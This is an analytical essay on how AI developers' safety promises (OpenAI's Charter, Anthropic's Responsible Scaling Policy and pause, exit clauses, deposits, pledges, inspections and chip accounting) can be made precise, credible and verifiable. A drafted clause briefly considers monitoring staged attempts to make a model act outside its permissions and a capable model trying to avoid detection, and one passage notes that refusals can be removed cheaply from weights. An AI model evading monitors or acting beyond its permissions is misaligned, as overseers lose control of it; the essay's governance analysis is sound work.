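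The Delaware and California conditions treat the Charter differently. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a commitment that the new company will be "using the principles" in the Charter. In its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the company "will publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC [public benefit corporation] will use". Publishing the Charter takes almost no effort. If the two sides disputed whether the rest of that sentence is a promise or only a description, the San Francisco court they agreed to use would decide. A rival hoping for OpenAI's help is not a party to the memorandum.

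The OpenAI Charter is also easy to confuse with the company's "Delaware charter", which is its certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates the company. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the mission set out in the certificate. The memorandum requires no such notice for edits to the OpenAI Charter, which contains the promise to assist. Not For Private Gain concluded that OpenAI had renewed the promise, but that it would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate, which it is not.

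OpenAI's directors could still decide to act on the promise. On safety and security issues they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' money. Because the promise appears in the Charter under "Long-term safety", a director could argue that this rule covers a decision to stop competing. However, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors, who would make that decision, also sit on the board of the business, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review by campaigners.

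OpenAI has meanwhile shifted its public emphasis to five principles that include no promise to stop or assist. Its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), set them out in April in *Our principles*, and in June OpenAI (2026) described them as the guide to its work. In the passage closest to such a promise, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, but he does not say what would trigger one or what OpenAI would do. He also promised openness about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but his post did not mention the Charter.

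OpenAI's website still carried the Charter, including the promise, in June 2026, so a press account carried by index.vn (2026) overstated the change when it called the new principles a "180-degree shift" on competition. OpenAI has neither withdrawn the promise nor explained how it would keep it. California can probably hold the company to little more than displaying the text, so a competitor would be unwise to plan on receiving help.

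### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known promise to refrain is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. Anthropic promised to pause training, regardless of what other developers did, if its models became dangerous before it had safeguards to match. The triggers were capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

Anthropic revised the policy several times, and its own record of the changes, kept by Anthropic (2026) on its website, shows how the terms moved:

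| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Extends the interval between capability tests from three months to six |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the threshold for AI research ability into two levels |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Exempts the company from protecting models against some insiders under one of its security standards |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrites the policy around public goals and regular risk reports |
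| 3.1 | April 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold and states that the company remains free to pause |

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy illustrates a benefit of exact wording. Because the policy had set a three-month deadline for testing, Anthropic could tell that it had finished one round three days late, and it said so. It then doubled the interval, arguing that a tight deadline led to rushed testing. That may well have been right, but Anthropic was changing a deadline that it had itself set and missed.

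A vaguer trigger caused more trouble because it became harder to assess as models approached it. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the first of two levels of AI research ability, at which AI can fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, the company replaced the policy.

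Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and the company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

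Gan's model supports only part of that argument. If just one of its three labs pauses, the risk still falls, though far less than it would under a common rule. A lone pause could raise the risk if rivals sped up in response, or if the lab that paused was the one most likely to have handled the technology well. Anthropic's reasoning relies on the second possibility, which any developer can believe applies to itself.

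Some of the old promise survives in conditional form. Version 3.0 includes "competitor-contingent commitments", under which Anthropic aims to meet the industry-wide standards if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. American companies are usually a few months apart, which might not count as a significant lead.

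In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving personal views on the change, an Anthropic employee expected some readers to be upset at the move away from "hard commitments". The employee pointed out that earlier versions of the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. So Anthropic had reserved the right to amend its 2023 promise from the beginning. Many outsiders thought the promise was firmer than that, and any who planned around it overestimated how much freedom Anthropic had given up.

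Researchers at the policy institute GovAI accepted the change with reservations. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow in practice. But the institute worries that other companies will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. An honest withdrawal corrects other people's expectations, which can make them less willing to hold back. In the assurance game, the withdrawal reduces *p*, the probability that a developer assigns to its rival's restraint.

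The statement in version 3.1 that Anthropic remains free to pause does little to raise *p* again, because every company has that freedom. Amodei went slightly further in November when he wrote that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The promised act is clear enough, but the trigger is a change in the company's own beliefs, which nobody else can observe.

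### Triggers that others can read

In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggested common limits with a more measurable trigger. The limits would be based on perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is the same as in a choice among eight equally likely options.

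A number is easier to write into an agreement than "AGI" or "dangerous", but the parties also have to measure it the same way. Labs divide text into units differently and test their models on different material, so a perplexity of 8 at one company might correspond to 10 at another. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report drawing on TechCrunch, says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that labs' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

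To make scores comparable, a usable version would need an outside body to hold a secret set of test texts, run every developer's model on it, and measure the result per character instead of per token. These scores would not capture gains from reinforcement learning, so the agreement would need a second threshold for what a model can do after that stage.

Calendar triggers avoid most measurement problems. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research requires no judgement about danger, but it does require a definition of when training ends. Developers often keep adjusting a model for months, so one that wanted to start using the model early could declare training finished and make the remaining changes afterwards. The wait also ends after 14 days even if the tests have gone badly.

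A commitment can set the earliest date on which a developer may go ahead and also require it to pass a test first. An unclear test result then keeps the restraint in place, whereas under Anthropic's old policy the company could continue as long as it judged that a model had not reached the threshold.

### When one party's exit depends on another's conduct

Other companies' policies also include exits tied to competitors' actions. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that the overall danger of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework gave the company more room, since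 whether it adopted its own protocols could depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones.

Under its 2025 wording, OpenAI would keep its safeguards unless it confirmed that a rival had fallen short, while under Anthropic's 2026 wording, Anthropic would meet the higher standard once it was confident that its rivals were meeting it. The two approaches could lead to the same conduct if everyone knew what every developer was doing. When developers are unsure about their rivals, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place but Anthropic's higher standard doesn't apply. Developers are normally unsure at present, as OpenAI's complaint about its rivals' unknown standards suggests.

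The starting point matters in the assurance game as well. Suppose two developers each promise to show restraint once the other does. Both can race indefinitely without breaking their word, because neither has to go first. If each instead promises restraint from 1 March unless the other is racing, both begin by holding back. A drafter who wants mutual restraint should therefore set a common starting date and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to leave.

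That arrangement is vulnerable to false alarms. Suppose four developers have such an agreement, and each has a 2% chance every month of wrongly concluding that a rival has broken it. The chance that all four get through a year without a mistake is 0.98^48, or about 38%. If one departure frees the others, the agreement is more likely than not to collapse within a year even if nobody cheats. Requiring an independent check that cuts the monthly error rate to 0.2% would raise the chance of surviving the year to about 91%.

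Deliberate excuses are harder to guard against than mistakes. A developer that wants to speed up can look for a rival with a weaker safeguard, and among half a dozen companies it will usually find one. The rival can then cite the first company's departure as grounds for its own, and both would be acting within the commitment's wording.

Leaving out the exit clause does not solve this problem, because a company that faces ruin if it keeps a promise will probably break or rewrite it. Anthropic rewrote its promise before the feared situation had arisen. A rewrite can also do more damage than a limited exit. Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise for every future case, when it could have kept the general promise and suspended a single safeguard for a stated period if a named competitor forced it to.

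An exit clause works better when it is slow and public to use, and when it releases a party only from the commitments that the rival's conduct justifies dropping. If a competitor releases a model without protection against misuse, a developer may be justified in relaxing its own misuse protections, but not its security against model theft. The developer should also have to resume the commitment once the competitor complies. In another setting, OpenAI has already accepted a much tighter exit. Its memorandum with California can end only if both sides agree in writing. Competitors might not give one another a permanent veto over leaving an agreement, but they could accept one that lasts a few months.

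### Rewriting one sentence

According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei said that he could extend Anthropic's six-week delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That condition leaves the judgement to Anthropic without specifying what progress would satisfy it or how long an extension would last.

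The company has written more exact terms elsewhere. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal, set in February with a target date of 1 January 2027, to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such flaws, and the company would write a report comparing the two sets of findings. In October it announced that it had met the goal early, after a comparison with outside findings from April to September. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal, but readers can at least see what the goal required.

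The same approach, with an outside judge and an exit added, might produce the following clause. The figures are illustrative.

> **Act.** Anthropic will not begin pretraining its next frontier model before 15 January 2027. Until pretraining begins, it will use no more computing power per month for reinforcement learning than it used in November 2026. **Trigger for starting.** From 15 January, Anthropic may begin once its embedded evaluators confirm in writing that (1) an outside team, given four weeks and an ordinary employee's access, has failed to steal a test model from the new computing systems, and (2) Anthropic's monitoring has caught at least 95 of 100 attempts, staged by the evaluators, to make a Claude model act outside its permissions. If the evaluators have not confirmed both, the delay continues for 30 days at a time, and Anthropic publishes the reason for each extension. **Exit.**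 Anthropic may begin without meeting condition 2 if the evaluators confirm that a named competitor has started training a more capable model without comparable monitoring. Anthropic must publish the evidence 21 days before it begins, and condition 1 still applies. The commitment ends on 30 June 2027 unless Anthropic renews it.

The limit on reinforcement learning closes the gap in the original delay. The theft test matches one of the delay's stated purposes. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is setting up new computing systems to protect model weights, the numbers that determine how a model processes information. The delay now continues if the evaluators are in doubt, because they must confirm success before training can start.

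Precise conditions also have drawbacks. A team that passes both tests might still have an unsafe model, and once a company has met its written conditions, employees will find it harder to argue for waiting longer. Anthropic would also have to give the evaluators a contract it could not cancel if they withheld approval. The number 95 is also open to challenge. If the staged attempts are easy, a monitoring system can catch all of them and still miss a capable model that is trying to avoid detection, so the evaluators would have to design the attempts without showing them to Anthropic first.

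The exit would be the hardest part to apply. Evaluators inside Anthropic cannot see what a competitor is training, so they could rarely confirm that it had stopped showing the same restraint unless it also let evaluators in. Anthropic would then still be bound by its promise while it suspected a rival of racing, which is when companies are most tempted to abandon their promises. The end date limits that risk to five and a half months from the earliest start.

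## Making a promise costly to break

Exact wording makes a breach easier to recognise, but a company that would gain from a breach may still commit one. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a party may have to be able to bind itself before it can constrain an adversary, a paradox that *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites. The usual example is an army that burns the bridge behind it. The enemy then has good reason to believe the army will fight, because it cannot retreat.

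A developer could do something similar by selling the chips it would need for a bigger training run, but few would go that far. Most commitments leave a party able to break them but impose a loss if it does. Whether that loss makes the promise credible depends on when it occurs and whether the party can avoid it by keeping its word.

### Costs paid now and costs paid on breaking

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a leader can show that a threat or commitment is serious. The leader can sink costs by spending money up front, for example on mobilising troops. Or the leader can tie hands by setting up a penalty for backing down, such as the anger of voters. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

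Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more, which gives four kinds of cost:

| Cost | When the party pays | Does keeping its word save the party the cost? | Example for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Delaying a training run |
| Instalment | Later | No | A fixed three-year contract with outside evaluators |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | A public promise that critics will quote after a breach |
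| Reducible | Now | Yes, the party gets it back | A deposit held by a third party |

Fearon and Quek were mainly interested in threats, where the aim is to look willing to fight. Sunk costs are much less useful for promises of restraint. Suppose a developer's rivals will hold back only if it first proves its good faith by spending money. Their restraint is worth $10 billion to the developer if it means to keep its promise, but $40 billion if it plans to race while they wait, because it also gets a $30 billion head start. A dishonest developer will therefore spend up to four times as much to be believed, and any sum large enough to deter it would also deter an honest one. Patell and Guest prove a general version of this for states and find that instalment costs fail for the same reason.

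This slightly weakens the evidence from Anthropic's six-week delay. A cautious company would wait alone, but so might a company that hoped to lull its rivals into waiting longer. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had this in mind, but the delay doesn't rule it out.

A penalty that applies only when a promise is broken can work without revealing who is honest. In Patell and Guest's model, the aggressive state and the restrained one both make the promise and keep it, as long as the aggressive state would forfeit at least as much by breaking it as it could gain. Other parties still don't know which kind of state they are dealing with, but the agreement doesn't require them to.

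In December 2017 Quek tested how people judge such costs by asking 1,707 American adults how likely a fictional country was to carry out a threat of war over territory. Each person read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 out of 10. Sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable only at 10. A reducible cost, which the country would get back if it carried out the threat, already did so at 2. The participants were members of the public judging a threat, so the result may not carry over to executives judging a promise, but it does suggest that people understand a deposit without much explanation.

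### What a developer can put at stake

Delayed training is close to a pure sunk cost, because a company can't recover the lost weeks whatever happens next. After waiting five weeks, it has much the same reason to start training early as it had in the first week.

Reassigning staff is a mixed case. If a company moves 200 researchers from making models more capable to making them safer, it loses their output while they learn the new work, and it would lose time again if it moved them back. The prospect of that second loss ties its hands slightly. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) describes a similar mixture in troop mobilisation, which costs money whether or not war follows and also raises the chance of winning one. Bluffing is possible in Slantchev's model, unlike in Fearon's. If AI models take over more of the research, the number of people a company assigns to it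 will become a less reliable measure of how fast the company can advance.

A public promise restrains a developer or state only if an audience will punish a breach. Quek cites a study by Marc Trachtenberg of a dozen great-power crises that found little evidence that such audiences were crucial in any of them. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. A company's shareholders might be just as forgiving, but its safety researchers might not be. A developer has more to lose from a breach if it expects fifty of them to leave than if it expects only a week of bad press.

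Disclosing a commitment to investors can add legal risk, because investors can sue a company that misled them. But a company that sincerely planned to wait and later changed its mind has not necessarily misled anyone. Investors would also have little reason to sue over a successful breach that made them richer. The commitment works better if breaking it triggers a payment. For example, a bond could require the company to repay its lenders immediately if it starts training before an agreed date.

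Giving power to an outside board comes closest to Schelling's idea, because executives can no longer decide alone. This holds only if they can't dismiss the board and the board controls something the company needs, such as the authorisation codes for its largest computing cluster. A board that can only object after the fact restrains the company little more than a public statement would. The board's members should also have no stake in the company's success. That is hard to arrange when nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the business, as they do at OpenAI.

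### Pricing a deposit

A deposit is easier to quantify. The party making the promise gives money or property to a third party, which returns it if the promise is kept and retains it after a breach. The deposit deters a breach only if its value multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds what the party would gain from the breach.

Suppose three labs are level, and Gan's fitted value of 0.075 a month describes how much a head start matters. A lab that secretly gains six weeks, or about 1.5 months, multiplies its odds against each rival by e^(0.075 × 1.5), or 1.119. Its chance of winning the prize rises from 33.3% to 1.119/3.119, or about 35.9%. If the prize is worth $1 trillion, the extra 2.5 percentage points are worth about $25 billion. If the others would detect the breach half the time, the deposit must exceed about $51 billion.

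| Head start | Chance of detection | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 90% | $28 billion |
| Six weeks | 50% | $51 billion |
| Six weeks | 10% | $255 billion |
| Three months | 50% | $103 billion |

The arithmetic is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the 0.075 and the prize is a round number. It leaves out the money a lab would earn by arriving earlier, which would raise the deposit needed. Other omissions would lower it, because a lab that broke its promise would add to a danger it shares, might lose staff and customers, and might see its rivals speed up once they found out. In the calculation, a lab that is caught also keeps its whole head start, which an agreement could try to prevent.

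If inspectors wrongly find a breach 5% of the time, an honest lab also risks its deposit, and cheating raises the chance of losing it only from 5% to 50%. To deter cheating, the deposit has to rise to about $57 billion, of which an honest lab would expect to lose $2.8 billion to false alarms. A company might reasonably refuse those terms even if it fully intended to keep its promise.

Few companies could hand over $51 billion in cash, but they could deposit their own shares instead. If a lab's entire value lies in its chance of the prize, the six-week breach makes the lab about 7.6% more valuable. With even odds of detection, its owners would have to forfeit a little over 14% of the company when caught to cancel the expected gain. That percentage is the same whether the prize is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, whereas a fixed sum would become too small as the prize grew. However, the shares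 would be worth nothing after a catastrophe, and they deter executives only as far as executives care about the owners' money.

### Pledges that depend on other signatures

A developer may be willing to accept such a penalty only if others do too. A conditional pledge addresses this by taking effect only once enough parties have signed.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing through about 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000. In each round, a developer can take precautions at a cost of 1 and advance at speed 1, or skip them and advance at speed 1.5. A winner that skipped precautions faces a set risk of a disaster in which it loses everything it gained.

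At a risk of 50%, two careful developers average a payoff of 51 a round each, and two careless ones average 38.5. If only one is careless, it averages 76 and its careful rival gets 0.6, so the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. With these speeds, both developers are better off if both are careful once the risk exceeds 33%, but carelessness still tends to spread until the risk reaches 78%. A commitment to be careful could help when the risk is between those two figures.

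Han and colleagues let the developers agree beforehand to take precautions, and the agreement stands only if both accept. One strategy is to offer the agreement, take precautions if the other side accepts, race if it declines, and punish a partner that accepts and then cheats. Against this strategy, a developer that declines gets a payoff of 38.5, instead of the 76 it would get by exploiting a careful rival. If it had accepted and kept its word, it would have received 51, less any cost of making the commitment.

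The punishment still matters, because a developer could accept and then cheat. Han and colleagues calculated which strategies would prevail in a population of 100 developers that copy one another's successes:

- **Risk below about 33%.** Developers mostly decline the agreement and skip precautions. The model counts this as the best outcome, since faster innovation outweighs the occasional disaster.
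- **The lower part of the 33–78% range.** The strategy of conditional care and punishment does best.
- **Higher risks.** Developers take precautions without any agreement.

Careful conduct was more common in the middle range when punishing slowed the cheat by 1 and the punisher by only 0.3. When punishing slowed both by 1, some cheats survived. Punishment by an outside institution had similar results, but it worked less well if it slowed the cheat by only 0.5, as one would expect, because a cheat slowed from 1.5 to 1 still advances as fast as an honest developer and hasn't paid for precautions.

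Two of the model's assumptions favour commitments and may not hold in real AI development. A developer learns after one round that its partner has cheated, and a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it. If a disaster harmed everyone, carelessness would do more collective harm than in the model, and it would be harder to justify leaving developers alone on the grounds that they had honestly declined to sign.

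When a pledge involves more than two parties, its drafter has to decide how many must sign before it takes effect. Suppose each of four developers has an 80% chance of signing, independently of the others. A pledge that needs all four has a 41% chance of taking effect, while one that needs at least three has an 82% chance. The looser rule could leave the most aggressive developer free to race against three that have promised to hold back, but requiring all four would let that developer block the pledge by refusing to sign.

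A company that expects someone else to refuse can also sign a conditional pledge and get credit for it without ever being bound. Asking companies to pay part of the deposit when they sign would make this less attractive.

In a matching pledge, a party promises to do as much as another does, as Altman did in September when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Matching can make delay much easier for a lab to accept. In Gan's baseline, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if a month's delay by every lab would reduce the cumulative hazard by 8.25%. If one of its two rivals will match the delay, the lab loses ground to only one competitor, and two-thirds of the hazard responds to its decision instead of one-third. By the same arithmetic, the required reduction falls to 2.25%. If both rivals match, it falls to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule.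 Most of the benefit comes from the first rival to match, so a drafter need not wait for everyone.

One party still has to make the first offer, and each needs to be able to see what the other has done.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Fear of crossing a dangerous threshold can lead parties to keep a pledge without a deposit, but only if they know roughly where the threshold is. Suppose four labs will each lose 20 in a catastrophe unless their delays total at least 12 months, and a lab loses 1 for each month it waits. Each promises to wait three months. A lab that skips its last month saves 1 but causes the catastrophe and loses 20, so each has good reason to keep its promise if it expects the others to.

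Now suppose the total they need is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 24 months, so the average is still 12. Skipping one month now raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/24. The lab loses 0.83 on average from the added risk but gains 1 by skipping. Every lab therefore does better by skipping, although the four of them together lose 3.3 from the added risk of each skipped month. This turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. If the labs could narrow the range to between 6 and 18 months, each lab would lose 1.67 from the added risk of a skipped month within that range, and a lab that expected the others to do their part would again want to wait.

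In Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg's laboratory games about climate negotiations, groups that knew the threshold for catastrophe usually avoided it, while cooperation collapsed in groups that were uncertain where the threshold was. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did much less harm to cooperation.

AI developers are closer to the uncertain groups, since nobody knows at what capability a model becomes uncontrollable. Research that narrowed the range of possible thresholds would make pledges easier to keep, even if it didn't directly reduce risk. An agreement can also set a precise limit, such as requiring a lab to forfeit its deposit if it trains a model above a stated amount of computing power. The lab then knows exactly when it will lose the money, even if nobody knows where the real danger starts.

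### A party that is about to become much stronger

All these penalties work only if the party will still feel them when it is deciding whether to break its promise. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why this condition can fail between states. A rising state may be unable to make any promise its weaker rival should believe, even if both understand each other's motives perfectly.

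A numerical example shows the difficulty. Two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's payoffs at 90% of this year's, so holding all of it for ever is worth 10. In a war today, each side would have an even chance of winning and the declining state would lose 1 from the fighting, leaving it with 4 on average. From next year, the rising state would win a war 80% of the time. It could then demand 90% of the value every year, because the declining state could expect no better from fighting. Even if the rising state gives up everything this year, the declining state gets only 1 now and 0.1 a year afterwards, worth 1.9 altogether. It therefore attacks at once, although an even split for ever would have been worth 5 to each side.

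The rising state may sincerely promise the even split, but next year it will have the power and the incentive to revise the bargain. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. He argues that a Russian promise to go easy on Austria-Hungary in the Balkans would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He doubts that Germany's fear alone caused the war, but thinks it made its leaders much more willing to risk one.

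A developer close to automating its own research is in a similar position. If it succeeds, its rivals may never again be able to punish it, so their best time to act is now. A rival company could race harder, and a rival government could resort to sabotage or an attack.

Fearon's remedy is for the rising party to transfer or limit the sources of its new strength, to make the shift in power smaller. Similarly, in classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make compensating gains.

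### Testing the remedies

Patell and Guest, of the research institutes GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, apply this problem to the United States. They consider what would happen if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way indefinitely across all forms of power, though they are not sure this is possible. Unlike a pledge not to race, the promise they study would let the United States keep building powerful AI but commit it not to use that AI to threaten another country's survival.

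They identify two reasons a rival might not believe the promise. Penalties that seem large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, and leaders and their aims change. In the paper's model, a rival refrains from attacking only if the chance that a restrained America turns aggressive is no higher than the harm of war divided by the harm of being dominated. If domination would be 20 times as bad as war, the rival will tolerate at most a 5% chance that America turns aggressive.

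Domestic law is a weak remedy. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over the use of force, which would make it harder for one president to act alone. But an unsuccessful 2014 bill on the subject would have covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack with AI-designed weapons might be over in an hour and involve no soldiers. Congress could write a better definition, but a future Congress could repeal it.

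Developers could also build AI models that refuse to help dominate other countries. But they can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights can remove its refusals cheaply. Other countries would have to confirm that no one was secretly keeping an unrestricted model. A restricted model might also help to build an unrestricted successor, or do ordinary scientific research that someone else turned into a weapon.

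The most direct way to make a promise costly to break is a deposit held by a third party, but Patell and Guest raise three difficulties with it. If the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive country can wait until the day after to break its promise. A politically acceptable sum may be too small to matter to a country with powerful AI. They raise the possibility of depositing historical artefacts instead, which AI would not make more plentiful. Finally, a country strong enough to dominate its rivals may be strong enough to take its deposit back by force.

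Their best candidate is computing power. The United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control, which could seize or destroy them after a breach. Because the United States could use the chips remotely all along, it would never need the deposit back. Unlike money, chips would probably become more valuable as AI improved. The arrangement also follows Fearon's remedy, since a breach would remove part of the strength that made the breach tempting.

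Keeping chips abroad as a guarantee works only if the chips at home are not enough. A country with 10% of its chips abroad could do without them, while one with 60% abroad would lose most of its capacity just when it needed it. The host would gain leverage and perhaps an opportunity to steal the models. To enforce the promise, it would also have to act before it came under attack itself, which is a lot to ask of a small country facing a much stronger one.

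An automatic penalty would take effect even if the host lacked the courage to impose it. Patell and Guest describe mechanisms that would disable important data centres or weapons if sensors detected an American first strike. The nearest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm under that deal would have restored some sanctions, whereas one in a system that could disable military data centres might leave a country defenceless. The country would therefore probably insist on an override, which would make the penalty depend on someone's decision again.

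None of these remedies would convince a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. Patell and Guest think the task is easier because no rival can be sure. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States gets it first, and a 50% chance that it would then use it to dominate others. The combined risk is 12.5%, well above the 5% that the rival in the earlier example would tolerate. Restraint measures that cut the last probability to 20% would lower the combined risk to 5%, without having to convince the rival that domination was impossible.

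Timing matters at least as much as the choice of remedy. A country or company that already has a decisive lead has little reason to put its chips under someone else's control, and no one can force it to. An agreement would have to move the chips in stages, for example by requiring a party to place six abroad before it installs another four at home, so that what it stands to lose grows along with its power.

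## Detecting a breach in time

A deposit deters a cheat only if someone notices the cheating, and the others can limit the harm only if they notice early. They must discover the breach and respond before the cheat builds a lead that nobody can reverse. If such a lead takes five months to build and a response takes two months to organise, the others have three months to discover the breach.

### An inspection every 90 days

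Suppose an agreement bans very large training runs, and one party secretly starts a run of 5×10^26 operations, the calculations that a chip performs. The party has 100,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, each of which can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40% of that speed. Together they perform 4×10^19 operations a second, and the run takes about 145 days, or about 14 days on a million chips.

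Inspectors who visit every 90 days are sure to arrive during the longer run, but they can easily miss the shorter one:

| Chips | Length of run | Chance that an inspection falls within it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | 100% |
| 250,000 | 58 days | 64% |
| 500,000 | 29 days | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 14 days | 16% |

These percentages assume that the party doesn't know when the inspectors are coming. If it does, it can start a 14-day run the morning after they leave and finish more than two months before the next visit. Unannounced visits at random intervals, averaging one every 90 days, would prevent this timing, but they would still miss the 14-day run about 85% of the time and the 145-day run about 20% of the time.

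Even an inspection that is sure to find the run may come too late. The inspectors might not arrive until day 90 of the 145-day run, which leaves 55 days for a response that takes two months. If they arrive after the run has ended, they may still find records of it, which could be enough to make the cheat forfeit a deposit. But by then the model exists and its owner can copy it. Only continuous monitoring is fast enough against a party with a million chips.

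### What a limit on computing power misses

A limit on training compute, the total number of operations in a training run, becomes looser as algorithms improve. If research halves the compute needed for a given result each year, then after two years a run of 1.25×10^26 operations produces the model the drafters wanted to prevent. That run takes 36 days on 100,000 chips, and inspectors have nothing to report because it is well under the limit. The drafters could lower the limit every year, but they can't know in advance how far to lower it. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

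A developer can also gain a lead by using its models internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human workday in September, although Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. This work doesn't require a banned training run. The chips are running finished models, as they do when customers use them.

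Internal use matters most if it begins to speed up research greatly. A developer that advances at five times the normal rate gains four months on its rivals for every month it goes unnoticed, so it could gain about a year between two inspections 90 days apart.

OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement would be triggered late. A forum critique from May 2026, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, points out that one of its indicators requires a fivefold acceleration lasting several months. By then, about three years' worth of progress could have accumulated. The critique also objects that OpenAI decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold. It proposes that an independent body test the models, with a halt once a model can succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two months. This would be easier to check, but the testers would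 need a supply of two-month tasks, which are slow to create and grade.

### Counting chips

Computing power is still the easiest thing to monitor, because large training runs need specialised chips that few companies can make. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking the chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres. The report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants states to be able to halt frontier AI development. Under the simplest arrangement, governments would declare their chips, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to confirm that none left the building. This needs no new technology and could begin as soon as governments let the inspectors in.

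Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres, because several could work together on one training run. A site with 5,000 chips would need almost eight years to complete the run in the example on its own, so an agreement might exempt it, but twenty such sites working together at full efficiency would need only 145 days. Slow connections between sites would lengthen the run, though methods for training across several sites are improving.

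Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. In compute accounting, an operator records the jobs its chips run, and a verifier re-runs some of them to check the record. The operator then has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a banned run. The standard has to be very strict for a large operator. If an operator with a million chips leaves 10% of its chip-hours unverified, it has the equivalent of 100,000 chips free, enough for the 145-day run. The verifier would have to account for 98% of the chip-hours to make that run take two years.

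Another approach is to make large training runs impractical by limiting the connections between chips. Chips exchange large amounts of data during training, while answering a user's question only requires sending a little text in and out. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to read anyone's code. But limiting connections would do little about internal use, because the chips could still run AI agents that do research. It would probably hinder reinforcement learning less than pretraining, since much of reinforcement learning consists of a model generating attempts at a problem.

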